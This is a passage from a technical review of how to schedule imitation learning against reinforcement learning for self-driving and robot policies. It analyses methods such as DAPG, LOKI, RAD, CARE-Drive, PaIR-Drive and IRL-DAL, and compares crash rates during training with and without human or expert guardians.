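A hard switch also wastes some of the demonstrations, as Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. Their example is a robot hand that must pick up a hammer and hit a nail. Recordings of the hitting help little until the hand can hold the hammer, and by then a hard switch has removed them from training. Similarly, a clone that always reaches the van in a bad position learns little from recordings of moving back into its lane.

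### A fixed weight

A constant imitation weight keeps the demonstrations in use, but it also biases the final policy. Suppose the expert leaves 0.5 metres when passing vans and the reward is highest at 1 metre. If the imitation and reinforcement learning losses both grow with the square of the error at the same rate, a policy trained with weights of 0.3 on imitation and 0.7 on reinforcement learning settles at 0.85 metres, however long training lasts.

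Jena and colleagues explain this by rewriting the cloning loss as an extra advantage for the expert's actions. The extra advantage equals how often the expert takes an action in a given situation divided by how often the learner does. If the learner takes the action a tenth as often as the expert, the extra advantage is 10. When they take it equally often, it is still 1, about the size of a typical PPO advantage after normalisation. This would explain why high fixed weights lowered the final scores in their robot tests.

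A racing agent in *Autonomous Racing using a Hybrid Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2021) trained for 5 million steps on a cloning loss, a GAIL reward, a task reward and a curiosity bonus. The cloning loss fell by more than 60% and levelled off at about 0.6. The paper concludes that imitation no longer affected the policy directly, but the loss would also level off if the imitation and reward gradients cancelled out.

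Another way to weaken imitation is to switch off the imitation losses at random for some examples. Bansal and colleagues found that this produced a better driver than giving them a lower weight. If the chance of keeping the losses equals the lower weight, both methods have the same average gradient. Any benefit must then come from the variation between updates, some of which depend only on collisions and road edges.

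### A weight that decays

Rajeswaran and colleagues' method, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), clones first and then adds a shrinking imitation term to reinforcement learning. *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2020) gives the update in round $k$ as

$$g_k = g_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_0\lambda_1^{\,k}\,g_{\mathrm{BC}}$$

where $g_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning gradient and $g_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the cloning gradient, added up over every recorded pair of situation and action. The weight shrinks so that imitation doesn't hold the policy back once it performs about as well as the demonstrator.

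With $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, the weight halves every

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95} \approx 13.5 \text{ rounds}$$

After 50 rounds, 7.7% of the initial imitation weight remains, and after 100 rounds, 0.6%. That decay rate suited the original experiments, which used 25 demonstrations and 100 rounds per task, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022). A driving project can't simply copy it. In Couto and Antonelo's CARLA setup, each round collected 2,400 steps, so the weight would halve every 54 minutes of simulated driving and drop below 1% after six hours, but scores took about 42 hours to level off.

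It is easier to choose the half-life $H$ first and calculate $\lambda_1 = 0.5^{1/H}$. A half-life of 200 rounds gives 0.9965.

The starting weight $\lambda_0$ needs similar care, because the formula sums over the demonstration examples instead of averaging them. Thirty minutes of recordings at ten steps a second contain 18,000 examples, 7.5 times as many as one of those rounds.

DAPG also differs from the schedule Jena and colleagues used to combine a cloning loss with GAIL. Their schedule starts with no weight on the learned reward and raises it as the cloning weight falls. DAPG applies the full reinforcement-learning gradient from the start, so an untrained critic can damage the policy immediately.

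A wider task may need a slower decay. In the 2022 paper, a robot hand trained for 100 rounds in a 30 cm strip succeeded more than 95% of the time there, but only 69% across a 50 cm strip. When trained on the full 50 cm, it took more than 200 rounds to pass 95%. At $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, imitation would have almost no influence during the second 100 rounds.

DAPG is common in research on robot hands, according to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025). The survey also cites a direct comparison in which AWAC, which constrains each policy improvement, learned faster from less data. A practical obstacle for camera-based driving is that the recordings have to stay available throughout training. Ramrakhya and colleagues note that DAPG's small datasets fit in memory. Replaying large image datasets while collecting new experience is a systems problem.

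### A randomly drawn switching time

Cheng and colleagues' method, LOKI, is a hard switch at a random moment. Before training, it draws the number of imitation rounds $K$ between a minimum $N_m$ and a maximum $N_M$, with later rounds more likely:

$$P(K=n) = \frac{n^d}{\sum_{m=N_m}^{N_M} m^d}$$

The researchers used $d = 3$ and set the minimum number of imitation rounds to half the maximum. If the maximum is 20, LOKI has a 2.4% chance of switching to reinforcement learning after the tenth round and a 19% chance of switching after the twentieth. On average, it switches after about 17 rounds.

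The draw is random because imitation doesn't improve the policy in every round. The theory guarantees only that the policies are close to the expert on average, so any one of them, including the last, may be poor. A random draw turns this guarantee into one about the policy that reinforcement learning starts from. Cheng and colleagues proved that training then goes almost as well as if it had started from the expert. The proof assumes imitation losses with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't generally provide.

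Like DAgger, LOKI needs an expert that can label the situations the learner reaches. The learner drives throughout the imitation phase, so the critic can train on that driving and is ready when reinforcement learning begins. The researchers also let updates in the imitation phase move the policy up to ten times as far as updates in the reinforcement learning phase, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reinforcement learning was unstable with the larger limit.

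Cheng and colleagues tested LOKI on five simulated tasks, including the Hopper and Walker robots, with 25 runs each and a deliberately mediocre expert. LOKI learned as fast as imitation at first, then matched reinforcement learning that started from the expert's own weights. A method that weighted the learner's and the expert's advantages equally did worse than reinforcement learning from scratch on the three walking and hopping tasks. They attribute this to the expert's critic, which had learned only from the expert controlling the robots and misjudged unfamiliar situations.

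The experiments had no comparison with a fixed switching time, so they support switching but don't show that the randomness helps.

### A weight that follows performance

Instead of fixing a timetable, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2024), in *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals*, use the agent's recent success rate $z$:

$$L = z\,L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda(1-z)\,L_{\mathrm{IL}}$$

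Here $z$ is the share of the last 100 episodes that succeeded. It starts at zero, so training begins as pure imitation, and imitation regains weight if performance later drops. The factor $\lambda$ compensates for differences in size between the two losses. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ to bring the lengths of their gradients in the network's last layer closer together. At a success rate of 60%, reinforcement learning then has roughly 60% of the influence on training and imitation 40%.

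They trained a four-wheeled robot to reach targets among obstacles, using DDPG. A program with a map of the area supplied the correct action at every step. These are average results in an unfamiliar simulated environment, from eight training runs per method:

| Method | Reached target (%) | Collided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 85.2 | 12.9 |
| Imitation only (DAgger) | 84.2 | 14.4 |
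| Performance-based mixture | 95.9 | 3.8 |

The mixture also needed about a quarter as much experience as reinforcement learning alone to reach the same success rate in training. When the researchers removed two helpful terms from the reward, reinforcement learning alone failed to converge in some runs, while the mixture still worked.

Mixing beat either method alone in these results, but the paper didn't test a decay or a hard switch, so we can't tell whether following performance beats them. The paper compared ways of setting $\lambda$, with four runs each. Fixed values of 10 and 40 did about as well as automatic adjustment when the robot copied the program's actions directly, while a value of 1 gave less consistent results. Getting the scale of $\lambda$ roughly right seems to matter more than adjusting it continually.

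For a car, basing the imitation weight on an average success rate $z$ can remove imitation too early. Suppose parked vans appear on 4% of routes, and the car fails all of those routes but no others. Then $z$ is 0.96 and imitation gets only 4% of the weight, even near parked vans, where the car always fails. Calculating $z$ separately for each manoeuvre would avoid this.

Performance can also act as a gate. Fenjiro and Benbrahim (2019), in *Optimal Combination of Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Self-driving Cars*, pretrain on demonstrations, then switch off the imitation loss but leave the recordings in the training data. One copy of the policy explores while another serves as a reference. At regular intervals, the reference takes over the explorer's weights if

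$$|R_{\text{explorer}} - R_{\text{reference}}| < \beta$$

where $R$ is the total reward and $\beta$ is a chosen margin. They report better results than cloning or reinforcement learning alone in Car Racing and CARLA. The rule as written has a flaw, though. With a margin of 50 and a reference score of 500, it rejects an explorer that scores 600 just as it rejects one that scores 400. Dropping the absolute value and setting only a lower limit would fix this.

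### Alternating updates

Another option is to alternate between complete reinforcement-learning steps and complete imitation steps. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, provide the most direct test of how much imitation to keep in driving. They cloned a policy from 2,000 hours of human driving, then continued training in photorealistic reconstructions of risky, dense traffic. PPO steps used the simulated driving, and imitation steps used the human recordings. The researchers tried five ratios and tested each policy on 337 reconstructed scenes that they had kept out of training. Their published rates correspond to these numbers of scenes:

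| PPO steps : imitation steps | Collided | Strayed too far from the human path or heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 77 | 22 |
| 1 : 0 | 48 | 27 |
| 2 : 1 | 46 | 20 |
| 4 : 1 | 30 | 21 |
| 8 : 1 | 42 | 28 |

Training with four PPO steps per imitation step gave the fewest collisions and kept the car closer to the human path than PPO alone did. The best ratio is uncertain because the 12-scene gap between 4:1 and 8:1 could be due to chance. The 18-scene gap between 4:1 and PPO alone is less likely to be due to chance.

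Even the row without imitation steps includes some imitation, because every policy started from the clone and the reward penalised leaving the human's path. The table therefore measures the effect of adding imitation steps when the reward already encourages humanlike driving. The best ratio could also change with the learning rate for either kind of step, because the ratio reflects only the number of steps and not how much each one changes the policy.

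Alternating PPO and cloning steps has the advantage that PPO trains only on the agent's own driving and the cloning loss uses only recordings. However, consecutive steps can undo each other when the rewarded actions differ from the demonstrated ones.

### A penalty on distance from the clone

A penalty can also use the cloned policy itself as an anchor, without going back to the recordings. Training then maximises

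$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}\big)$$

where $G$ is the return from a drive and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, averaged over the situations the car reaches.

For a single decision, the best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the clone waits behind the van 99% of the time and pulls out 1% of the time, and pulling out earns 2 points more than waiting. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy pulls out 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it pulls out 36% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it nearly always does. If the clone never pulls out, the best policy never does either for any positive $\beta$, because the penalty for pulling out is infinite.

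The penalty applies even in situations that no one recorded, whereas a cloning loss covers only the recordings. This is useful when the clone behaves sensibly in those situations. If the car has drifted towards the kerb and the clone hasn't learned to recover, the penalty preserves the clone's mistake.

The choice of reference policy matters as much as the strength of the penalty. Using a fixed clone as the reference limits the total change, while using one that training updates limits only the change since the last update. With steering noise of 0.14, shifting the average command by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.26. If training then updates the reference and shifts the command by another 0.1 in the same direction, the divergence from the new reference is again 0.26, but the divergence from the original clone is 1.02.

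The strength can also change during training. The penalties weakened in both Ramrakhya and colleagues' work on the house-searching robot and Zhang and colleagues' work on the highway agent.

### GRPO: comparing plans without a critic

Several recent driving systems replace PPO with its critic-free relative, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each scene, GRPO samples a group of $G$ plans, scores each with the reward $r_i$ and compares them with one another:

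$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The policy update then uses PPO's clipped ratio, usually with a distance penalty added.

Suppose four plans for passing the van score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the last one because it ends in a collision. Their advantages are +0.76, +0.48, +0.48 and −1.72. The policy becomes more likely to choose the safe plans and less likely to choose the one that ends in a collision.

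GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the risk of starting reinforcement learning with an inaccurate one after cloning. But it has to try several plans from the same starting point, which is only practical in simulation. Each plan also gets a single score, which doesn't show which part of the plan was bad. Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If three plans score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the best gets an advantage of +1.73, the same magnitude as the collision's in the first example.

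### CARE-Drive: alternating between parts of the planner

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, combine a GRPO variant with a staged schedule. Their main network predicts a four-second path from camera images. Two smaller networks then correct it, one adjusting the car's positions and the other its heading. Training has eight stages of five epochs each, where an epoch is one pass through the data:

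1. The main network learns by imitation, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. The heading network learns from recorded headings.
3. It trains on the driving reward.
4. It continues on the same reward, with the policy from the end of stage 3 as the new reference for the distance penalty.
5. The position network learns from recorded positions while the heading network stays fixed.
6. It trains on the driving reward.
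7. It continues, with a bonus for progress on plans that pass all the safety and comfort checks.
8. The heading network adapts to the corrected positions, again by reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested the system on NAVSIM v1, a benchmark built from real driving logs. It simulates each plan for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements, then gives it a score out of 100 based on safety, progress and comfort. The main network alone scored 86.5. Adding the heading network raised the score to 87.6, the position network to 88.7 and the final adaptation to 88.8.

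Training both correction networks together did worse than leaving them out, scoring 85.7 after supervised training and 83.7 after reinforcement learning. This is evidence for training the two networks in turn. It is only weak evidence about alternating imitation and reward on one policy, because each correction network is trained on recordings, then on reward, and never returns to the recordings.

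The benefit of the refreshed reference is also unclear. Stage 4 raised the validation score from 89.6 to 90.1, but it also restarted the optimiser and added five epochs. The paper reports no run with those two changes and the old reference.

### PaIR-Drive: training in parallel instead of in sequence

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, object to sequential training. They argue that the policy can drift during reinforcement learning until it drives worse than the clone, and that dependence on the clone limits how good the policy can get. They also think alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because both objectives still train the same network.

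PaIR-Drive trains two branches separately. The first learns to copy the human's path. The second starts from that path and uses GRPO to find better ones, exploring a tree of alternatives such as moving left or right, speeding up and slowing down. On the road there is no human path, so the second branch starts from the first branch's plan instead. A scorer network then predicts the reward of each candidate path and picks one.

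The main comparison uses Transfuser, an existing imitation-trained driver. NAVSIM v2 adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, among others. Its extended-comfort component penalises abrupt changes from one plan to the next.

| Training | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Extended comfort (v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.0 | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 87.9 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
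| Parallel branches | 89.7 | 86.6 | 74.2 |

The parallel system scored highest overall on both versions, but its extended comfort fell by 13.5 points, while sequential training improved comfort slightly. Extended comfort has a small weight in the v2 score, so the fall lowers that score by at most 1.7 points, though passengers might mind it more than the weight suggests.

The parallel and sequential systems differ in more than the order of training, because only the parallel one has the tree of alternatives and the scorer. Lian and colleagues tested the parallel system with and without the tree, letting each version choose the best of six plans. With the tree, it scored 93.3 on v1 and 88.5 on v2. Without the tree, it scored 88.8 and 81.6 when the network produced its plans one way, and 87.9 and 83.8 when it produced them another way. The last two scores are identical to those of sequential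 training, so the parallel arrangement has little or no clear advantage without the tree.

Adding the scorer alone to DiffusionDrive, a stronger imitation-trained driver, also raised the v1 score, from 88.1 to 90.2. The full parallel system reached 91.2, so the scorer could account for 2.1 of the 3.1 points gained. The paper instead compares 90.2 with 94.0, the full system's score with the best of six plans.

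The paper doesn't test the sequential policy with the same tree and scorer, which a fair comparison would require. Its results don't show harmful drift either, since sequential GRPO improved Transfuser by 3.9 points. The argument that the clone limits later reinforcement learning is stronger, because reinforcement learning has difficulty finding manoeuvres that the clone never produces. But PaIR-Drive also depends on its clone, scoring 89.7 with Transfuser's plans, 91.2 with DiffusionDrive's and 95.5 with the human's path.

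### Choosing a schedule

No driving study appears to have used the same clone, reward and simulator to compare a hard switch, a decaying weight, a random switching time, a performance-based weight and a distance penalty. *RAD* compares only ratios within one alternating schedule, and PaIR-Drive's comparison also changes the planner. The evidence for decaying, random and performance-based schedules comes mainly from robotics.

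The available evidence favours keeping some imitation at first if the cloned policy is good, then reducing it as the policy improves and checking how the policy handles rare manoeuvres before each reduction. Koeberle and colleagues' roundabout results suggest starting with a lower imitation weight if the cloned policy is poor.

| Schedule | Published setting | Source | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
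| Hard switch | Cloning, then PPO | *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* | Simulated highway |
| Fixed weight | Several constant weights on the cloning loss | Jena and colleagues | Simulated robots |
| Decaying weight | $\lambda_0\lambda_1^{\,k}$, over 100 rounds | Rajeswaran and colleagues | Simulated robot hand |
| Random switching time | $d=3$, minimum half the maximum | Cheng and colleagues | Simulated robots |
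| Performance-based weight | Success over the last 100 episodes | Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar | Wheeled robot |
| Performance gate | Reward within a margin of the reference | Fenjiro and Benbrahim | Car Racing, CARLA |
| Alternating updates | Four PPO steps to one imitation step | Gao and colleagues | Reconstructed traffic |
| Alternating components | Eight five-epoch stages, refreshed reference | Ma and colleagues | NAVSIM v1 |
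| Distance penalty | Shrinks during training | Ramrakhya and colleagues | House-searching robot |
| Parallel branches | GRPO with 15 plans per group | Lian and colleagues | NAVSIM v1 and v2 |

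## A complete three-method curriculum worked through: IRL-DAL

IRL-DAL combines behavioural cloning, a GAIL reward and PPO in one driving agent, and its published settings are detailed enough to follow the curriculum step by step. Hosseini Miangoleh, Jalal Aghdasian and Abdollahi (2026) trained the agent in Webots, a robot simulator, on curved multi-lane city roads with moving obstacles. They report that it completed 96.3% of its drives and had 0.05 collisions per 1,000 steps. The training run lasted only 50,000 steps, or about 83 minutes of driving at ten decisions a second.

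### Phase 1: the expert drives

The expert is a finite state machine, a rule-based program that uses sensor readings to switch between four modes: lane following, obstacle avoidance, driving straight and returning to the lane. The program controls the car for 20,000 steps, or 33 minutes, and the policy learns to copy it. The policy's inputs are a 64 × 64 camera image and 180 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR).

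A cloning update follows every 1,000 steps, for a total of 20 in this phase. The loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's, plus a tiny penalty on large weights. The same recordings train a diffusion planner to produce sequences of eight expert actions, or 0.8 seconds of driving. The planner later serves as the shield, which replaces dangerous actions.

The replay buffer stores each recorded step under the expert's current mode, and training samples evenly across the modes. This balances the samples by manoeuvre without hand labelling, because the expert's mode serves as the label.

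Another driving project, *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), fixed the ratio of human to agent training data at 1:1. Before this change, the agent sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of a drive, even though a person had demonstrated it several times. This happened because the person intervened less over time, so the agent's own data came to outnumber the demonstrations.

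### Phase 2: 50 minutes of PPO

The remaining 30,000 steps each go as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the expert calculates its own action for the same situation.
2. If the car is in danger, the planner's action partly or wholly replaces the policy's.
3. The simulator carries out the result and returns an environment reward, and the discriminator scores how expert-like the executed action was.
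4. The two are added with weights of 0.7 for the environment reward and 0.3 for the GAIL reward.

The settings imply this number of updates:

| Update | Interval (steps) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,000, then 500 | 20 | Up to 60 |
| Diffusion planner | 500 | 40 | None |
| Discriminator | 2,000 | None | 15 |
| PPO | 2,048 | None | About 15 |

Phase 2 therefore schedules up to three times as many cloning updates as phase 1, or about four for every PPO update. These counts don't directly measure each method's influence, because each PPO update consists of 320 small steps and the settings don't list the number of steps in a cloning update. Cloning also has better data in phase 2, because the expert labels situations the learner has reached, as in DAgger. Imitation alone can therefore correct covariate shift in this phase.

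Fifteen rounds is very little training for PPO. Couto and Antonelo's scores in CARLA took roughly 600 rounds to level off. IRL-DAL also lacks the precautions that helped in PIRLNav. The critic has had no training when phase 2 begins, PPO updates the policy from its first rollout, and the learning rate of 0.0003 is 20 times PIRLNav's final rate. The frequent cloning updates may explain why the policy keeps its cloned behaviour.

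IRL-DAL uses the always-positive GAIL reward, which favours long drives. The environment reward adds to this bias because it has a positive minimum whenever the car is safe. The reward for reaching the goal therefore has to be larger than what the car could collect by waiting, and the high success rates suggest that it was.

### The planner as a shield

The planner becomes active when the nearest LiDAR reading drops below 3 metres or the car strays too far from the lane centre. The car then executes a blend:

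$$a_{\text{executed}} = w\,a_{\text{planner}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

The weight $w$ grows with the danger and is set to 1 below 1.5 metres, although smoothing over time can delay the change. A reading below 1 metre counts as a collision and ends the drive.

At 36 km/h the car covers a metre per step, so it gets from the trigger to the collision limit in two steps. Braking at 8 m/s² over those two metres can stop the car only if it is travelling at about 20 km/h or less. Blending can also be dangerous. If the policy steers left to pass the van, the planner steers equally far right to stay behind it, and $w$ is 0.5, the car goes straight ahead.

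To make its plans safer, the planner adjusts them at each of its 100 denoising steps to reduce an "energy", the sum of five penalties. These penalties are for distance from the lane centre, closeness to obstacles, abrupt changes, unsteady driving and difference from the expert's actions. In the published equations, however, the lane and obstacle penalties depend only on where the car is now, so they are the same for every plan and can't make one score better than another.

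Of the other three penalties, the one for unsteadiness has a weight of 0.5 and pulls steering towards zero, while the expert penalty has a weight of 2 and pulls it towards the expert's choice. If we ignore smoothness, the two balance at 80% of the expert's steering angle. Unless the code differs from the equations, the adjustment therefore mainly moves the plan towards what the expert would do. The planner can still avoid obstacles, because it has learned from the expert's manoeuvres and receives LiDAR statistics as input. The expert penalty is optional, and without it the adjustment would favour smooth, straight driving at a set speed, which would do little to help the car avoid a van beside it.

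### Which action PPO learns from

Each intervention involves three actions for the same moment: the policy's proposal, the blend the car executed and the expert's choice. The paper is inconsistent about which action it stores. One equation puts the expert's action in PPO's buffer with the reward for the executed action. The algorithm listing stores the executed and expert actions together, then runs PPO on "collected rollouts".

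The difference matters because PPO can't treat an expert's actions as if its own policy had chosen them. Santana explains that PPO's probability ratio corrects only for changes in the policy since it collected the data.

Suppose the policy's average command is straight ahead, with steering noise of 0.14, and the expert steers 0.5 to the left. The policy would steer that far left about once in 5,600 decisions. Moving the policy's average left by only 0.007 raises the probability of the expert's action by 20%. If that action is in the buffer, clipping then stops PPO from learning any more from it in that round.

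PPO can also credit the reward to the wrong action. If the expert would have pulled out but the planner braked late and received a near-miss penalty, PPO may learn to avoid pulling out, even though the car never pulled out.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ways of storing corrected actions, using five algorithms with ten seeds each on a simulated quadrotor. Storing the policy's own proposal, with a penalty whenever the shield changed it, gave the best results. Storing the replacement action impaired training when the shield substituted a different action outright, and the effect was prominent with PPO. IRL-DAL's equation departs further from PPO's assumption that the policy chose the stored action, since the stored action is neither the one the policy proposed nor the one the car carried out.

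There are at least two clean solutions. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats the shield as part of the environment. PPO trains on the proposed action and the reward that followed, as if the car had responded unexpectedly to a dangerous command. On a simulated humanoid robot walking near a protected area, this gave a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the reward earned without a shield.

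The other solution is to split the data by who chose the action. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that ask a vision-language model for help. PPO updates the policy only on steps where the learner chose the action, a cloning loss covers the steps where the teacher did, and the critic trains on both. IRL-DAL already has a cloning loss and expert labels, so it could adopt this with few changes. Its code may already do something similar, since the algorithm listing is compatible with running PPO on the policy's own proposals.

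### The ablation

Hosseini Miangoleh and colleagues trained four versions of the agent, each with ten random seeds. They added one component at a time until the last version, which added both the correction of stored actions and an adaptive mask. According to their project page, the mask emphasises the road just ahead at high speed and the car's immediate surroundings near a hazard.

| Version | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Average time between collisions (min) | Successful drives (%) | Cloning loss |
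|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with uniform sampling | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 2.6 | 78.1 | 0.171 |
| + balanced replay | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 5.6 | 88.4 | 0.123 |
| + diffusion planner | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 11 | 92.0 | 0.130 |
| + mask and correction | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 33 | 96.3 | 0.074 |

The differences in collision rate are large compared with the variation between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. One collision every 33 minutes is still far too many for a real road, even though "collision" here means a LiDAR reading below 1 metre, which may not involve contact, depending on where the sensor sits on the car.

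Balanced replay produced the largest absolute drop in the table, from 0.63 to 0.30. Standard PPO has no replay buffer, so the improvement probably came through the cloning updates and the discriminator, which do sample from one. The lower cloning loss fits that explanation, which would mean the drop came from better imitation.

The table doesn't test imitation-first training, because every version includes the cloning phase. Even the version labelled PPO has a cloning loss, which suggests that it went through that phase too. Every version also includes the GAIL reward. A figure shows smoother paths with that reward than without it, but gives no collision counts. There are also no results for the expert alone or for the clone at the end of phase 1. If the expert also collides about once every 33 minutes, the agent may only have learned to copy it.

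### Whether the shield was on

It is unclear whether the planner could still intervene when the researchers counted collisions. They report that interventions had fallen almost to zero by the end of training, which suggests that the final policy seldom needed the planner. But even rare interventions could prevent a large share of the remaining collisions.

The published collision rates may be averages over the whole 50,000-step training run, including the 20,000 steps in which the expert drove. If collisions happen independently, 50,000 steps at the first version's rate would produce about 31.5 ± 5.6 collisions, or 0.63 ± 0.11 per 1,000 steps. The final version would have 2.5 ± 1.6, or 0.05 ± 0.03 per 1,000 steps. Both ranges are close to the published variation between seeds, but this is only a hint, because a separate test of the same length would show the same variation. If the rates are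 averages over training, the final version's rate in phase 2 could be as high as 0.083 per 1,000 steps.

Testing with the shield on is reasonable if the car will also have it on the road. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with a suitable shield, a policy trained and deployed behind it can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adds that the policy learns to work with its shield, so the same shield should be kept at deployment. Keeping it would be difficult for IRL-DAL if the planner relies on the expert's action.

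A test without the shield measures what the policy itself has learned. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) tests its agent this way after every 200 training steps, running 100 episodes without the intervening expert in scenes not used in training.

### An ablation that would settle it

Removing phase 1 alone would be a poor test, because up to 60 cloning updates in phase 2 could rebuild the clone. The comparison needs to separate early cloning, later cloning, the GAIL reward and PPO:

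| Version | Cloning in phase 1 | Cloning in phase 2 | GAIL reward | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full curriculum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No early cloning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warm start only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No GAIL reward | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PPO only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Imitation only | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The expert and the phase 1 clone should take the same tests. Every version should train with the same planner, since the planner also learns from demonstrations. The tests should cover new routes with the shield on and off. PPO without imitation also needs a second, much longer run, because 50,000 steps would be too few for it to learn to drive.

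Comparing the full curriculum with imitation alone would show whether PPO and the GAIL reward add anything to copying the expert. Comparing the warm start with PPO alone would directly test imitation-first training, provided the researchers also count collisions and shield interventions from the first PPO step.

*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) has already tried part of this with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded driving. The collision rate in safety-critical scenes was 87.3% without a cloning term, 29.9% with a cloning weight of 0.1 and 48.8% with a weight of 1. Removing the imitation reward cut route completion from 46.5% to 26.5%. Imitation probably matters more there than in IRL-DAL, because an offline learner can't try an action and learn it was a mistake.

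The tests also need to be long enough to detect differences in collision rate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.05 collisions per 1,000 steps from 0.10, each version needs about 470,000 test steps. That is 13 hours of simulated driving, or 78 minutes for each of ten seeds.

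## Crashes during training: does starting from imitation reduce them?

A policy cloned from a competent driver should crash less in its first hours of reinforcement learning than one that starts by steering at random. Few studies have tested this directly. The largest published reductions in training crashes came from letting a person or program take over when the car got into danger, and the policies in those studies had generally not been cloned from a driver first.

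### Where training crashes matter

A crash in simulation usually requires only a reset. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a racing agent for 2.5 million steps in under 15 minutes, using 15 parallel simulations, before trying it on a small real car. Preventing the simulated crashes would have saved very little time.

Crashes waste more time when a simulator can't run faster than real time. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024) uses one such simulator, the racing game Assetto Corsa. At 25 steps a second, ten million steps take 111 hours on one machine, and an agent that keeps leaving the track wastes much of that time.

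Crashes matter most when the learner drives a real vehicle, where they can injure people. They also matter when a person has to supervise the learner, because nobody can stay alert for a million training steps.

Crash counts are hard to compare across papers. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) counts leaving the lane as well as crashing, while other studies count only collisions. Totals also depend on how long training lasts, so it helps to calculate the rate per step as well.

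### An expert who can take over

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes EGPO, a method that pairs the learner with a guardian made up of an expert policy and a switch. At each step the learner proposes an action. If the expert's probability density for that action is at least a threshold $\eta$, the car carries it out. Otherwise the switch replaces it with the expert's own action. The learner trains on both kinds of step with SAC, and a penalty discourages it from causing too many takeovers.

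In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) replaced the guardian with a person and removed the reward. Their method, HACO, learns to assign higher values to the person's actions than to the agent's actions that the person overrode. Training starts without recorded demonstrations.

Both projects used the MetaDrive driving simulator, and Peng and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a human guardian on one map. The table compares the human-guarded learners with unguarded ones. The "Lagrangian" versions automatically adjust their crash penalty to stay within a set limit.

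| Source | Method | Training steps | Training crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Success in tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | EGPO with a human | 15,000 | 6 | 0.4 | 90 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | 285 | 1.4 | 60 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 185,000 | 453 | 2.4 | 94 |
| Li and colleagues | HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83 |
| | SAC with crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82 |
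| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73 |
| | PPO with crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69 |

HACO had 92 times fewer crashes than SAC with a crash penalty, mostly because it trained for 33 times fewer steps. Per step, it crashed 2.8 times less often. That figure slightly understates HACO's advantage, because SAC's average includes a long period after it had learned to drive. HACO still crashed 30 times in 50 minutes, or once every 100 seconds, even though a person kept their hands on the wheel throughout and overrode it in 8,316 of the 30,000 steps.

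In the same experiments, two imitation methods, HG-DAgger and IWR, used an hour of recorded driving as well as human takeovers, and had 38 and 77 crashes respectively. Each ran only once, but there is no sign that adding the recordings made training safer than takeovers alone. GAIL used the same recordings without a guardian and crashed about 3,700 times, so imitation methods that learn by driving are not necessarily safe during training.

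Takeovers also work on real vehicles. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an unmanned ground vehicle with a related method, H-DSAC, starting from random weights. A person did much of the driving at first and took over less often as the policy improved, until the vehicle could drive by itself.

### What a guardian can guarantee

Peng and colleagues derived a limit on the risk during training:

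$$\text{risk} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\Big)$$

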